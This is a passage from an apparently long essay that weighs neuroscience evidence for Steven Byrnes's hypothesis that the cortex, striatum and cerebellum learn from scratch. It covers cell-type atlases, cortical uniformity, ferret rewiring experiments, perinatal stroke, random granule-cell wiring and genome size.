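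The evidence for the innate detectors is stronger. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* (Cisek, 2022) describes circuits in the tectum, which is called the superior colliculus in mammals. In many species, a weak stimulus that resembles prey activates a circuit for approaching it. A large, fast-looming shape activates an escape circuit, which has a higher threshold and shuts off the approach. Researchers have found these circuits in lampreys, fish, amphibians, birds and mammals.

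Byrnes sees the same arrangement in insects. In a fruit fly, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which he thinks learns from scratch, and to a separate region, the lateral horn. He also mentions a study of the worm *C. elegans* that found one smell pathway for learned responses and another for innate ones. He thinks two pathways fit his view better than evolutionary pretraining, which suggests a single pathway that starts out useful and then adjusts. But he says he is no expert on the worm and doesn't know how far its learning pathway starts from scratch. A pathway that specialises in learning could still start with some useful connections, so finding one doesn't rule out pretraining.

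The two systems are also not fully separate. Cisek describes a route through the thalamus that carries visual information from the tectum to the striatum and to the pallium, the part of the early vertebrate brain that became the cortex. He proposes that animals could use this route to learn new signs of food or danger by combining the outputs of detectors they were born with. A cortex with such inputs could still learn from scratch, because it would have to learn what they were useful for. But learning would be easier than if it received only raw signals from the eyes.

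### The triune brain

This may remind readers of the "lizard brain", an idea from the triune brain theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan developed and popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory divides the brain into three layers that supposedly evolved one after another. The innermost, "reptilian" layer consisted of the brainstem and the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. Around it was the limbic system, which included the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus. According to the theory, the neocortex evolved last and was the seat of human intelligence.

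Byrnes calls the theory "rubbish" but admits that his own looks rather like it. Its evolutionary story is the worst part, because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers about half a billion years ago. Cisek hypothesizes that the pallium and striatum of these animals were already learning which action suited which situation, with bursts of dopamine as the reinforcement signal. He also proposes that the whole telencephalon evolved from part of the hypothalamus. Byrnes accordingly treats both of his subsystems as ancient. He thinks that early vertebrates had a simple learner, steered by a simple brainstem and hypothalamus, and that both subsystems became much more elaborate later.

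He also moves the striatum from MacLean's reptilian layer to the group that learns from scratch, and the hypothalamus from the limbic system to the group that includes the brainstem.

In Byrnes's view, every motive ultimately depends on the Steering Subsystem, including curiosity and compassion, and Chen and Macosko agree. He therefore considers it a mistake to think that our nobler motives come from the neocortex and our base ones from below it. He finds this mistake in Hawkins, who writes in *A Thousand Brains* that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values of its own. Hawkins also writes that "we" are this model, and that we imagine a better future while an ignorant "old brain" threatens to ruin it. Byrnes points out that a model without goals couldn't want a better future.

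Byrnes keeps one idea that the triune theory also encouraged, that animals need a large Learning Subsystem to be flexible and recognisably intelligent. The telencephalon takes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees and 77% in some parrots, but only 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. These figures leave out the cerebellum and include the pallidum, so they match his Learning Subsystem only roughly. They are also weak evidence about how the telencephalon starts out, because we might still expect cleverer animals to have a bigger one if it came with a lot of innate knowledge.

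### Counting the kinds of cells

If the genes have to build hundreds of separate rules into the hypothalamus and brainstem, but only a few learning algorithms into the cortex, the difference might be visible in the cells. Biologists can now check this by reading the RNA in single cells. Nearly all of an animal's cells contain the same genes but use different ones, and a gene in use produces RNA, so a cell's RNA shows which genes it is using. Biologists then group cells with similar patterns of gene use into types.

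Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, identified the types of cell in each structure across the whole mouse brain. They read the RNA from individual cell nuclei and combined the results with Slide-seq, a method that records where in a slice of tissue the RNA came from. The diversity of cell types was "remarkably high" in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. Distinguishing most types from all the others required a combination of at least three genes.

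Many neuroscientists would once have expected the cortex to have the most cell types. In 2004, Richard Masland estimated from his work on the retina that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000. Chen and Macosko say that the recent atlases instead show largely the same types repeated within each of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, with modest local differences. Most of the small clusters of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own.

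To compare the regions, Chen and Macosko took the number of cell types in each mouse region and set it against the number of neurons there, which they got from a separate atlas. They describe the relation as a power law. If N is the number of neurons and T the number of types, then

T = cNᵏ

where c is a constant and the exponent k determines how fast the number of types grows. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope k. As an invented example, take two regions, one with 16 times as many neurons as the other. If k is 0.25, the larger region has twice as many types. If k is 1.25, it has 32 times as many.

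Chen and Macosko report an exponent below 1 for the Learning Subsystem and above 1 for the Steering Subsystem. Their text gives no numerical values, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. An exponent above 1 can hold only over a limited range of sizes, since a region can't have more neuron types than neurons.

They think the two subsystems grew in different ways during evolution. The cortex could expand by adding more copies of the same units, as engineers make an artificial network larger without rewriting its code. This would help explain how the human cortex became twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only six million years. The Steering Subsystem could not grow like that, because extra copies of the circuit for swallowing don't help an animal vomit. Each new behaviour needs different inputs, outputs and timing, and so tends to need new types of cell. This is plausible, but the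 graph compares regions within the mouse brain, and differences between those regions may not reflect how brains grew over millions of years.

The counts depend on how finely biologists divide the types and how many cells they sample. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas*, cite earlier work that found about 100 cell populations in the mouse's primary motor cortex alone. So the cortex is not simple, and the contrast depends on other cortical areas reusing most of those types. There is less evidence from primates. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* (2023) refers to "tremendous cellular heterogeneity" in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but is based on samples from only small portions of each.

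Chen and Macosko include the thalamus among the regions with the greatest diversity of cells, but they assign it to neither subsystem. If Byrnes is right that the thalamus helps run the cortex's learning algorithm, then a structure with many kinds of cells can still do a good deal to support learning.

Chen and Macosko's preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, is not an independent check on Byrnes either. In the acknowledgements, they thank him for inspiring the subsystem concept and for help during the writing. Chen also worked on the 2023 atlas, according to a sympathetic article in Asterisk, which calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details". Byrnes did publish the main division in 2022, before the atlas came out, so he didn't draw it to fit the cell counts, but he moved the pallidum after the atlas came out.

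Even if the counts are right, they don't show that the cortex begins with random weights. Training an artificial network changes its weights but not its kinds of units. The mice in the atlas were adults, so their cortex must already have contained a great deal of learned knowledge, and none of it shows up as extra cell types. Innate knowledge stored in the connections could also be missing from the counts. We'd expect a general-purpose learner to have repeated hardware, but a cortex pretrained by evolution could have it too. To use the cell counts as an argument against pretraining, Byrnes would need to show that genes can't set up useful connections among so many similar cells, which depends on the wiring and the size of the genome.

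The hypothalamus may also have so many types of neuron for another reason. Bechtel and Huang, in *Decentering Cognition*, explain that neurons in the cortex communicate mostly across synapses, while many neurons elsewhere release chemicals that spread widely and affect any cell with the right receptor. There, two neurons with different jobs will often need to make different chemicals or receptors, and so will use different genes. In the cortex, two neurons could have different jobs just because they connect to different cells. A count based on gene use would then find more types in the hypothalamus even if the cortex had as much innate organisation.

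### How clean is the division?

Bechtel and Huang object to the common picture of the neocortex as the place where thinking happens, with the rest of the brain supporting it, though they don't discuss Byrnes. They describe the brain as a network of different information processors with none at the top. For example, some neurons in the hypothalamus promote wakefulness by releasing a chemical called hypocretin. When an animal goes without food, its level of the hormone leptin falls, these neurons become more active and the animal stays awake. This looks like one of Byrnes's rules, but the same neurons also receive signals from the amygdala and the lateral septum, which he counts among the parts that learn. What an animal has learned may therefore affect whether it stays awake.

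Bechtel and Huang's account of the basal ganglia fits Byrnes's division less well. The output structures of the basal ganglia normally inhibit other parts of the brain. The striatum can reduce this inhibition through one pathway and increase it through another, which helps select what the animal does next. But one of the output structures is in the pallidum and another is in the midbrain, so Byrnes's boundary divides a single circuit. Bechtel and Huang also regard the basal ganglia as a different kind of mechanism from the cortex. Byrnes can accept that, since he doesn't require all the learners to use the same algorithm, but it means that his Learning Subsystem is a looser grouping than the name suggests.

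They also mention research on cats whose cortex had been removed, in which the remaining structures were enough for much of the animals' ordinary behaviour. This fits Byrnes's claim that the brainstem and hypothalamus can do a lot without the cortex. But it doesn't show what those two structures can do on their own, because the cats still had a striatum and a cerebellum.

Byrnes accepts that the boundary is partly a matter of convention. A reader of his post on the two subsystems asked whether curiosity might come from the way the telencephalon is organised, without a special drive in the brainstem. He replied that signals from the telencephalon certainly help to determine rewards. He added that if a connection from a point in the telencephalon to a point in the brainstem does something specific and important, it is "a little bit arbitrary" which of the two the circuit belongs to. In the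 examples he had seen, he thought it made more sense to count the circuit with the brainstem and hypothalamus. This is harmless for most purposes, but it could make the hypothesis too easy to defend. If he assigned circuits to the Steering Subsystem just because they were innate, the claim that the Learning Subsystem contains no innate circuits would be true by definition. He avoids this problem as long as he first sets the boundary by anatomy and then looks for innate knowledge in the Learning Subsystem.

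## The argument from the sameness of the cortex

The part of the neocortex that handles vision and the part that handles speech look much alike under a microscope. Byrnes thinks this is a reason to believe that the cortex learns from scratch. His argument in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* goes as follows:

1. Every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. (This is cortical uniformity.)
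2. In an adult, different parts of the cortex do very different jobs, such as seeing, hearing, moving, speaking and planning.
3. One algorithm could end up doing such different jobs only by learning from different inputs and training signals.
4. So the cortex learns from scratch.

Few people would dispute that areas of the adult cortex do different jobs. The argument depends on whether the cortex is uniform, and on whether only learning can explain how uniform tissue comes to do so many things. If the argument fails, Byrnes has one less argument for the hypothesis, but the hypothesis could still be true because it doesn't require uniformity.

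### Layers and columns

In a typical area of neocortex, signals from the thalamus arrive mostly in layer 4, counting from the surface. Cells there pass the signals up to layers 2 and 3, which send fibres to other parts of the cortex. Layer 5 sends much of the output to the striatum, brainstem and spinal cord. Cells stacked above one another have many connections with each other, so Mountcastle could treat a vertical column as the repeating unit.

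Even opponents of uniformity find the resemblance between areas striking. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued against a single cortical circuit in a talk at MIT, *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* (Marcus, 2014). He admitted that someone who knew only what the areas do would expect Broca's area, which is important for speech, to look entirely different from visual cortex. He also described work on the part of the rodent cortex that handles touch, where the types of cell present were enough to predict about 75% of the variation in how the cells connected.

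Not all cortex has six layers. The hippocampus and the areas for smell have about three, and the primary visual cortex of primates has more than six. The number changes gradually, with intermediate kinds of cortex between the three-layered and six-layered kinds, and Byrnes takes this as evidence that the two run related algorithms. If the algorithms were unrelated, he argues, there would be no working intermediates, just as no series of small changes turns a program for sorting lists into one for solving logic puzzles while keeping it useful at every step. By contrast, an engineer can gradually shrink some of a neural network's layers to nothing and still have it learn at every stage.

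The gradual change across the cortex is a good argument against unrelated algorithms, but it doesn't rule out innate knowledge. For example, a convolutional network could have a filter of 3 by 3 pixels in which the middle weight is 1 and the eight weights around it all equal s. When s is 1, the filter adds up nine neighbouring pixels and blurs the picture. When s is 0, it copies the picture. When s is −1/8, its output is zero wherever the brightness is even, so it picks out edges and spots. The filter works at every value of s from 1 to −1/8, and only the weights change. A gradual change across the cortex could therefore also come from innate weights that differ from place to place.

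### Can "hyperparameter" absorb any difference?

Byrnes accepts that cortical areas differ, but he compares them to copies of one learning algorithm with different hyperparameters, different training signals and a complex architecture. He says a researcher who really understood how one area of neocortex worked would be well on the way to understanding all the others.

Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, list many of these differences:

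- In the primary visual cortex, about 75% of the inhibitory neurons in one comparison contain a protein called parvalbumin. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, neurons with a different protein are the most common.
- The main excitatory cells of the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the tiny bumps that receive signals, as those in the primary visual areas.
- Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly when signals arrive in quick succession, but some in the frontal cortex get stronger, which may help to keep activity going after a stimulus has gone.
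- In motor cortex the strongest local connections run down from layer 2 to layer 5. In the primary sensory areas, connections running upwards are prominent.

Byrnes could call every item on this list a hyperparameter or part of the architecture. The number of spines affects how many inputs a cell can combine, and the behaviour of the synapses affects how long a signal lasts. Each description is plausible, but it is hard to think of an anatomical difference that he couldn't describe that way.

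The claim of uniformity can be made more precise by imagining a single program for the whole cortex, with settings that vary by area. Byrnes cites a map that divides the human cortex into 180 areas. If each area had 20 settings, the genes would have to supply 3,600 numbers, far fewer than the roughly hundred trillion synapses whose strengths those settings would help adjust. Uniformity would then be true if every area could run the program with only its settings changed, and false if some areas needed code that others lacked. Nobody has written the program, so for now anatomy can neither refute uniformity nor do much to confirm it.

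The genetic evidence that Marcus and his co-authors cite is just as ambiguous, because both sides are trying to infer what a circuit computes from its components. Marcus and his co-authors report that nearby cortical areas use more similar sets of genes than distant ones, and they mention a review of 65 genes that are especially active in particular regions. They take this as a sign of diversity. But Byrnes would also expect a gradual change with distance if settings varied smoothly across one sheet, and the recent mouse atlases show largely the same cell types across the cortex.

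Experiments that change an area's connections could tell us more. In 2020 Byrnes predicted that if nerves for controlling movement came out of visual cortex, the tissue could control movement, though not quite as well as motor cortex does. An experiment could contradict this by showing that visual cortex cannot learn to control movement at all, even with the right inputs, outputs and training signals. Settings would be hard to use as an explanation for that failure.

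### Ten computations

Marcus and his colleagues think the cortex contains many kinds of building block, each suited to a different operation. Their table of ten candidates, which they call a preliminary guess, includes classifying what the eyes see, holding something in working memory, choosing between actions, routing information, putting events in order, and variable binding. Variable binding means temporarily linking a role to whatever fills it, as when a listener works out that "dog" is the subject of a sentence and "cat" the object.

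Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, tried to explain all ten with one algorithm. In his account, the cortex builds a huge number of small predictive models and combines them into larger ones. A model for "purple" and a model for "jar" combine into a model for "purple jar". Working memory might then just be active models fading slowly after use. For variable binding, he suggests that the model for "you" predicts a noun, the model for "jump" predicts a verb, and a third model predicts a noun followed by a verb, so that together they produce "You jump".

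Byrnes said at the time that he hadn't thought deeply about the language example, and he later added a warning that the post contains mistakes. The example also doesn't explain how a listener tells subject from object. Either noun in "the dog chased the cat" can play either role, so predicting that a noun is present isn't enough. But several entries in the table give little reason to think that different parts of the cortex compute different things. Marcus and his co-authors place both routing and gain control (adjusting how strongly neurons respond) in many cortical areas. They attribute decision making partly to the basal ganglia, so that entry would depend on what the cortex connects to.

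Marcus has a more precise reason for thinking that one kind of pattern recogniser isn't enough. He trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Each output unit learns its weights separately, and the last one never had to produce a 1 during training. When he then gave the networks an odd number, they got the last digit wrong. A person who understands the rule "give back what you received" applies it to odd numbers without further practice. Marcus concluded that some of the brain's circuits must be able to handle variables.

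In 2014 Marcus could add that networks of this kind had made no real progress in understanding natural language. That point is much weaker now, because engineers have since trained transformers, which repeat the same kind of layer many times, to write fluent text. The same basic design can also produce images, music or commands for a robot. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information between words depending on what those words are, which is a form of routing. So a repeated circuit can contain special machinery. Marcus had allowed for this when he said that the cortex might repeat one very complicated circuit. He thought that would be a problem only for people who hope to explain the brain with a few simple principles.

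### Does sameness require learning?

Transformers are also Byrnes's example of how one algorithm can come to do many jobs. He says he can't see how anyone could accept cortical uniformity, reject learning from scratch and still explain what areas of the adult cortex do.

Transformers suggest how a uniform cortex could still begin with knowledge. An engineer can take two identical, untrained networks and copy into one the weights of a network that writes, and into the other the weights of a network that composes music. The two networks then do different jobs without any training of their own, even though they have the same architecture and run the same algorithm. Supporters of evolutionary pretraining could say that genes do something roughly similar for the cortex by giving each area different starting weights.

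Marcus and his co-authors suggest that, in living tissue, the shapes of the cells and their places in the layers could be much the same everywhere, while local molecular rules govern what they call the "last mile" of wiring. For example, a layer 5 cell with one molecular tag might strengthen its connection to any cell with a matching tag, while a neighbour with a different tag learns from activity. An anatomist who didn't trace the synapses would see the same circuit in both places. They present this as a hypothesis and say that nobody knows whether such a code operates at that scale.

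So the sameness of the cortex doesn't by itself show that it learns from scratch. As with the cell counts, Byrnes also needs to show that genes can't set useful weights in so many places. He could avoid this by defining "the same algorithm" to include random starting weights, but then the argument would assume its conclusion.

Uniformity still makes it more likely that the cortex begins without knowledge. If each area had its own innate knowledge, we might expect the areas' circuits to differ more obviously, as they do in the hypothalamus and brainstem. And if one area can do another's job when it receives the other's input, then at least that job doesn't depend on innate knowledge in the area that usually does it.

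### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

The best-known experiments of this kind come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. The researchers operated on newborn ferrets to cut the auditory part of the thalamus off from its normal input. Fibres growing from the eyes then connected to it. The auditory thalamus kept its usual connections to the cortex, so the primary auditory cortex developed while receiving signals from the eyes.

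In normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to lines at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles. Across the cortex's surface, the preferred angles are arranged around central points like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for the same pattern in four rewired ferrets by showing them striped images and measuring changes in the light reflected by the cortex. They found pinwheels in the auditory cortex, and neurons there preferred particular angles as strongly as neurons in the visual cortex of three normal ferrets did.

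The map was cruder than a normal one. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regular. The connections within the cortex had changed too. An injected tracer marked about 12 patches of connected cells in both normal visual cortex and rewired auditory cortex, but only about 4 in normal auditory cortex.

Natural selection would not have favoured a map of visual angles in a ferret's auditory cortex, so the map must have come from the new input together with some more general way of organising it. Cells that already responded to light are unlikely to explain the whole map. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets respond to light, but Sharma and his colleagues could not detect any visual response in the primary auditory cortex of two normal ferrets.

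The same laboratory also tested what these animals could do with the new signals, in an experiment described in Mind Hacks' blog post *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006). The researchers rewired only one hemisphere in each ferret. Through its normal hemisphere, they taught the ferret to go to one side when it saw a light and to the other when it heard a sound. Then they showed it a light whose signals reached only the rewired hemisphere. The ferret went to the side for lights. It should have gone to the side for sounds if it always treated activity in auditory cortex as sound.

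The ferrets kept this ability after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway in the rewired hemisphere, and lost most of it after they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. So the ability depended on the auditory cortex. The animals could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones through the rewired pathway, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer nevertheless deny that this is true reorganisation. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), they reserve that word for cases in which an area receives new input, begins to perform a computation it could not normally perform, and thereby affects behaviour. They point out that a ferret can notice a light without using the map of angles, so the experiment doesn't show that the map was useful to it. In their view, the auditory cortex applied a general ability to detect signals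 to a new kind of signal. The original researchers had similarly written that primary sensory areas may perform "similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

This criticism hardly weakens Byrnes's position. He thinks auditory cortex had the same algorithm as visual cortex all along, not that it changes its algorithm when it receives visual input. So if Makin and Krakauer are right about the ferrets, primary sensory cortex is much as he describes it. They disagree with him about how far the similarity extends.

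The ferret experiments are limited evidence about language and planning because, as Marcus and his co-authors note, hearing and vision might share a pattern recogniser that language and planning don't use. They knew of no successful attempt to send visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, and nine years later Makin and Krakauer still called the likely result an open question. The review *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* also describes how the rewired auditory thalamus kept its normal arrangement of cells. The cortex kept some of its auditory features too, and these could be innate settings or something closer to innate knowledge.

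### The cortex of the blind and the deaf

The visual cortex of a person blind from birth never receives its normal input, and it has not been surgically rewired to receive another. Early studies found that the primary visual cortex of blind people was active when they read Braille. In one experiment, magnetic pulses aimed at the back of the head doubled their mistakes. Many neuroscientists concluded that touch had taken over the visual cortex, as one would expect if cortex learns from whatever input it receives.

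Makin and Krakauer think that this conclusion has not held up. Pulses to the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses to the area that receives touch from the reading hand, which would be surprising if the visual cortex were processing touch. Magnetic pulses also affect areas beyond their target, and later work suggested that the pulses to the visual cortex interfered with understanding words. Most of the unusual activity is in higher visual areas, several steps from the eyes, and some of these areas also respond to touch and sound in sighted people.

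These higher areas also seem to respond to the same kinds of things in blind people as in sighted people. One of them responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people, and in blind people it responds more to the feel of model hands than to the feel of other objects. Researchers have also compared patterns of activity on the underside of the brain for many categories of object. The patterns that sounds produced in blind people resembled those that pictures produced in sighted people.

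This shows that an area doesn't need visual experience to specialise in bodies, but not that it knew about bodies at birth. The blind volunteers had spent years touching and hearing people, and an area connected to other parts of the brain that deal with bodies could have learned about bodies from those parts.

Experiments on deaf cats support a similar reading. One team compared three cats born deaf with three hearing cats and found that the deaf cats were better at locating things at the edge of their view and at detecting movement. The researchers then cooled parts of the deaf cats' auditory cortex to switch them off temporarily. Cooling an area that normally locates sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage in locating things, and cooling a different auditory area removed their advantage in detecting movement. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect their vision.

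In the ferrets, by contrast, primary auditory cortex did become useful for vision. The obvious difference is that it received signals from the eyes through the thalamus. Uniform tissue can learn only from signals that reach it, so Byrnes can explain why deafness alone doesn't make primary auditory cortex visual. But his account then depends heavily on the wiring plan, and wiring could become as convenient an explanation as hyperparameters unless someone traces an area's connections before predicting what it will take over.

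Children who gain their sight late are harder for him to explain. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who were born with them. According to Makin and Krakauer, the children could immediately see something, and were fooled by the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because they lie across converging railway tracks. A visual cortex that had learned nothing about sight should not have been able to process perspective. But some light may have passed through the cataracts and allowed the children to learn a little before surgery. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge this possibility and respond with an experiment on fish whose visual circuits developed without any activity. Fish have no neocortex, so the experiment doesn't show how a child's cortex came to process perspective.

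### Language after a stroke at birth

About one baby in 4,000 has a stroke around the time of birth, according to Georgetown University Medical Center (2022). In most adults, severe damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere causes lasting problems with language. Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, studied teenagers and young adults who had suffered this kind of damage from a stroke as newborns, and compared them with their healthy siblings. The stroke survivors understood sentences as well as their siblings did, but did worse on some tasks that didn't involve language.

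Brain scans showed that nearly all the participants processed sentences in the right hemisphere. Newport and her colleagues call this reorganisation "highly constrained" because language was almost always in the regions that mirror the usual ones on the left, rather than wherever there was healthy tissue. The right hemisphere also processes the emotion in a speaker's voice, and the participants could still do this normally, using tissue partly separate from the tissue they used for sentences.

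Makin and Krakauer see this as another case of an existing ability becoming stronger. The right hemisphere normally plays some part in language, and some healthy people rely on it more than on the left. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Children Use Both Brain Hemispheres to Understand Language, Unlike Adults* supports the idea that young children can use either side. Makin and Krakauer also stress that most babies who have such strokes develop lifelong disabilities, which is hard to explain if any healthy cortex can take over any job.

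The recovery of language shows that the left hemisphere isn't necessary for it, but both views can explain that. If language depends on a general learner with suitable connections, the matching region in the right hemisphere is the best substitute because its connections are the most similar. If language depends on an innate module, there could be a copy in each hemisphere. Normal grammar in an area with quite different connections would be much better evidence for uniformity, but these patients don't provide it.

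### Why functions have usual places

Recognising faces depends on nearly the same patch of cortex in most people, on the underside of the brain towards the back. If the cortex were uniform and learned everything, we might expect face recognition to end up in a different place in each person. According to the innate-module account, the location is consistent because genes put a device for recognising faces there.

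Byrnes can explain the location by wiring. In his 2020 post, he suggested that if an animal needs concepts that connect several kinds of information, the genes only have to bring them together in one part of the cortex, and the learning algorithm will then reliably form the concepts there. An area for faces might arise where detailed signals from the centre of vision meet connections to regions that deal with other people. Since people have roughly the same connections and see a lot of faces, they would develop the area in about the same place.

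Reading is a good test of whether a fixed location requires an innate module. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so a reading module has had too little time to evolve. Yet literate adults have an area that responds especially strongly to written words, nearly always in the same part of the left hemisphere. Seydell-Greenwald, Vladyko and colleagues (2025), in *Right-Lateralization of the Visual Word Form Area after Left-Hemisphere Perinatal Stroke*, investigated why it is on the left. One theory was that the left hemisphere is better suited to the shapes of letters. Another was that words compete for space with faces and other images, and a third was that the reading area develops on the same side as language.

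Researchers scanned people whose language had moved to the right hemisphere after a large stroke at birth, as they looked at invented words and pictures of places. All of them could read well. Their reading area was on the right, although the tissue on the left that normally becomes the reading area was undamaged and responded normally to places. The reading area apparently developed on the right because the language regions it works with were there.

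This is strong evidence that connections can determine where a learned function ends up. It doesn't show that face recognition works the same way, because primates have had millions of years to evolve a face module. Raising monkeys that never see a face is a more direct test, because they should still have a face area if it is innate but not if it depends on learning.

### The cerebellum and striatum

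Byrnes makes a similar argument about the cerebellum, which also has a wide range of functions. Some neuroscientists have proposed that it performs one operation, the "universal cerebellar transform", on whatever signals it receives. Byrnes strongly believes this, but says there is no consensus. The argument has the same gap for the cerebellum as for the cortex.

His case for a uniform striatum is weaker. He points out that its parts seem to develop from a single structure in the embryo, and he thinks they all contain the same main type of neuron, the medium spiny neuron. He suspects he is the first to write the phrase "striatal uniformity".

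## The argument from random wiring and a small genome

Genes may be unable to put knowledge into some parts of the brain, however much it would help the animal. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes points out that many signals entering the cortex and the cerebellum first pass through a layer of cells whose connections he believes are random. He argues that whatever receives signals from such a layer has to learn what they mean. He also thinks the human genome is far too small to list the connections of so many cells.

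### Pattern separation

In neuroscience, "pattern separation" is a way of making similar inputs easier to tell apart. A small number of input fibres feeds a much larger number of cells. Each cell connects to a random handful of the fibres and fires only when several of them are active together. These cells send their output to a second layer through connections that change with learning. The equivalent in an artificial network is a very wide first layer with fixed random weights, followed by an ordinary trained layer.

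Suppose the wide layer has 1,000 cells and any smell makes 50 of them fire. Each cell that fires for smell A has a 5% chance of also firing for an unrelated smell B, so on average the two smells share

50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 cells.

The overlap varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so two unrelated smells would very rarely share as many as ten cells.

An added reading cell connects to all 1,000 cells, with every connection starting at strength 0. When the animal smells A and gets a shock, each connection from an active cell rises to 1. The next time the animal smells A, the reading cell receives a total input of 50, compared with about 2.5 for B. If its threshold is 25, it has learned to respond to A but not to B after a single shock.

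The same learning rule would do badly without the wide layer. In Byrnes's example, five patterns arrive on the same 30 input lines and differ only slightly in the strength of each signal. Strengthening those 30 connections after one pattern would increase the response to all five. In the wide layer, the five patterns might activate entirely different cells.

Random mixing also helps a simple learner with combinations. Suppose red berries and round berries are good to eat, but berries that are both red and round are poisonous. A cell that adds a weight for "red" to a weight for "round" can't learn this, because if either weight is enough to make it fire, the two together must be as well. But a wide random layer will probably contain a cell that fires only when red and round occur together, and a strong negative connection from that cell can stop the first one from firing. An engineer would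 usually train the random layer too, but Byrnes suspects that passing error signals back through several layers is much harder for neurons than training one layer.

Most of the cells that do this mixing are tiny granule cells. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, also contains them. In insects, the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body do the same mixing. Byrnes also includes the granule cells in layer 4 of many areas of the neocortex. This is his most doubtful example, even though his hypothesis depends most on the neocortex.

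### Evidence from the fruit fly

The fruit fly's mushroom body is small enough for researchers to trace its wiring cell by cell. According to *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*, it has about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. They get most of their input from about 150 neurons that carry smell signals. These neurons get their signals from 54 small clusters called glomeruli, each of which gathers signals from one type of smell receptor.

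In one experiment, researchers identified the glomeruli that send input to 200 individual Kenyon cells. Each cell combined a different set. The researchers found no order in these sets when they compared the glomeruli by the smells they respond to, their anatomy or their developmental origin.

Byrnes cites evidence that genetically identical flies have different wiring. If the genes determined wiring that only looked random, as a definition determines the digits of π, these flies would all have the same wiring. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, also describe the connections as highly random and different in each individual. They report that flies can learn from arbitrary patterns of input. A pattern therefore needs no innate meaning for the mushroom body to use it.

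The wiring is not completely random, however. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, tested whether the connections are random and found some structure in the inputs to Kenyon cells. Byrnes allows for this by claiming only that the wiring is random locally. Genes may influence which fibres reach a cluster of a few dozen granule cells, but he thinks the cells within the cluster connect to nearby fibres at random.

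### Why the next layer has to learn

Suppose a Kenyon cell in one fly responds to a mixture of chemicals found in ripe fruit, while the cell in the same position in the fly's sister responds to something else. The genes then can't specify which cell to connect to the feeding circuit, just as they couldn't use a mouse's visual cortex as its bird detector.

Natural selection can't solve this problem. A mutation might strengthen the connection from one Kenyon cell to the feeding circuit and happen to help the fly that has it. The fly's offspring would inherit the strong connection, but in them the cell would respond to other smells, so the benefit would disappear. Byrnes concludes that cells that receive input from a random layer would still learn from scratch even under strong evolutionary pressure for useful starting weights. This argument is therefore more useful to him than the one from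 the cortex's uniformity, because a cortex pretrained by evolution could also be uniform.

But he overstates it when he says that learning is the only way to do anything useful with the output of a random layer. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, studied the output neurons that read the fly's Kenyon cells. A smell activates different Kenyon cells in different flies, yet the output neurons respond to it similarly in all of them. They found that this similarity does not require learning. It arises because each output neuron receives signals from many Kenyon cells, and the total response of the Kenyon cells is similar from fly to fly.

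In the example with 1,000 cells, suppose that smell A makes 50 cells fire in every animal and a stronger smell, C, makes 90 fire, though the particular cells differ between animals. A reading cell with a threshold of 70 and a connection of strength 1 from every cell will respond to C but not to A in every animal, before any learning. Genes could then connect it to a circuit for backing away from strong smells. But the reading cell couldn't distinguish C from any other smell that makes 90 cells fire. A random layer therefore prevents innate knowledge of particular smells, but innate circuits can still make some use of the total amount of activity.

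### How much the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so holds 2 bits, so the whole genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes (GB). Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, rounds this up to 1 GB and compares it to about an hour of streaming video.

A granule cell in the cerebellum has about four inputs. If each comes from one of 100 nearby fibres, it takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, to specify one of them. A list for the whole cerebellum would need

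50 billion × 4 × 6.64 bits ≈ 1.33 trillion bits ≈ 166 GB.

This is more than 200 times what the genome can hold. Because the order of a cell's four inputs doesn't matter, a more compact list could fit into about 137 GB, but that is still far too much. Zador mentions that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, and even that would be too small.

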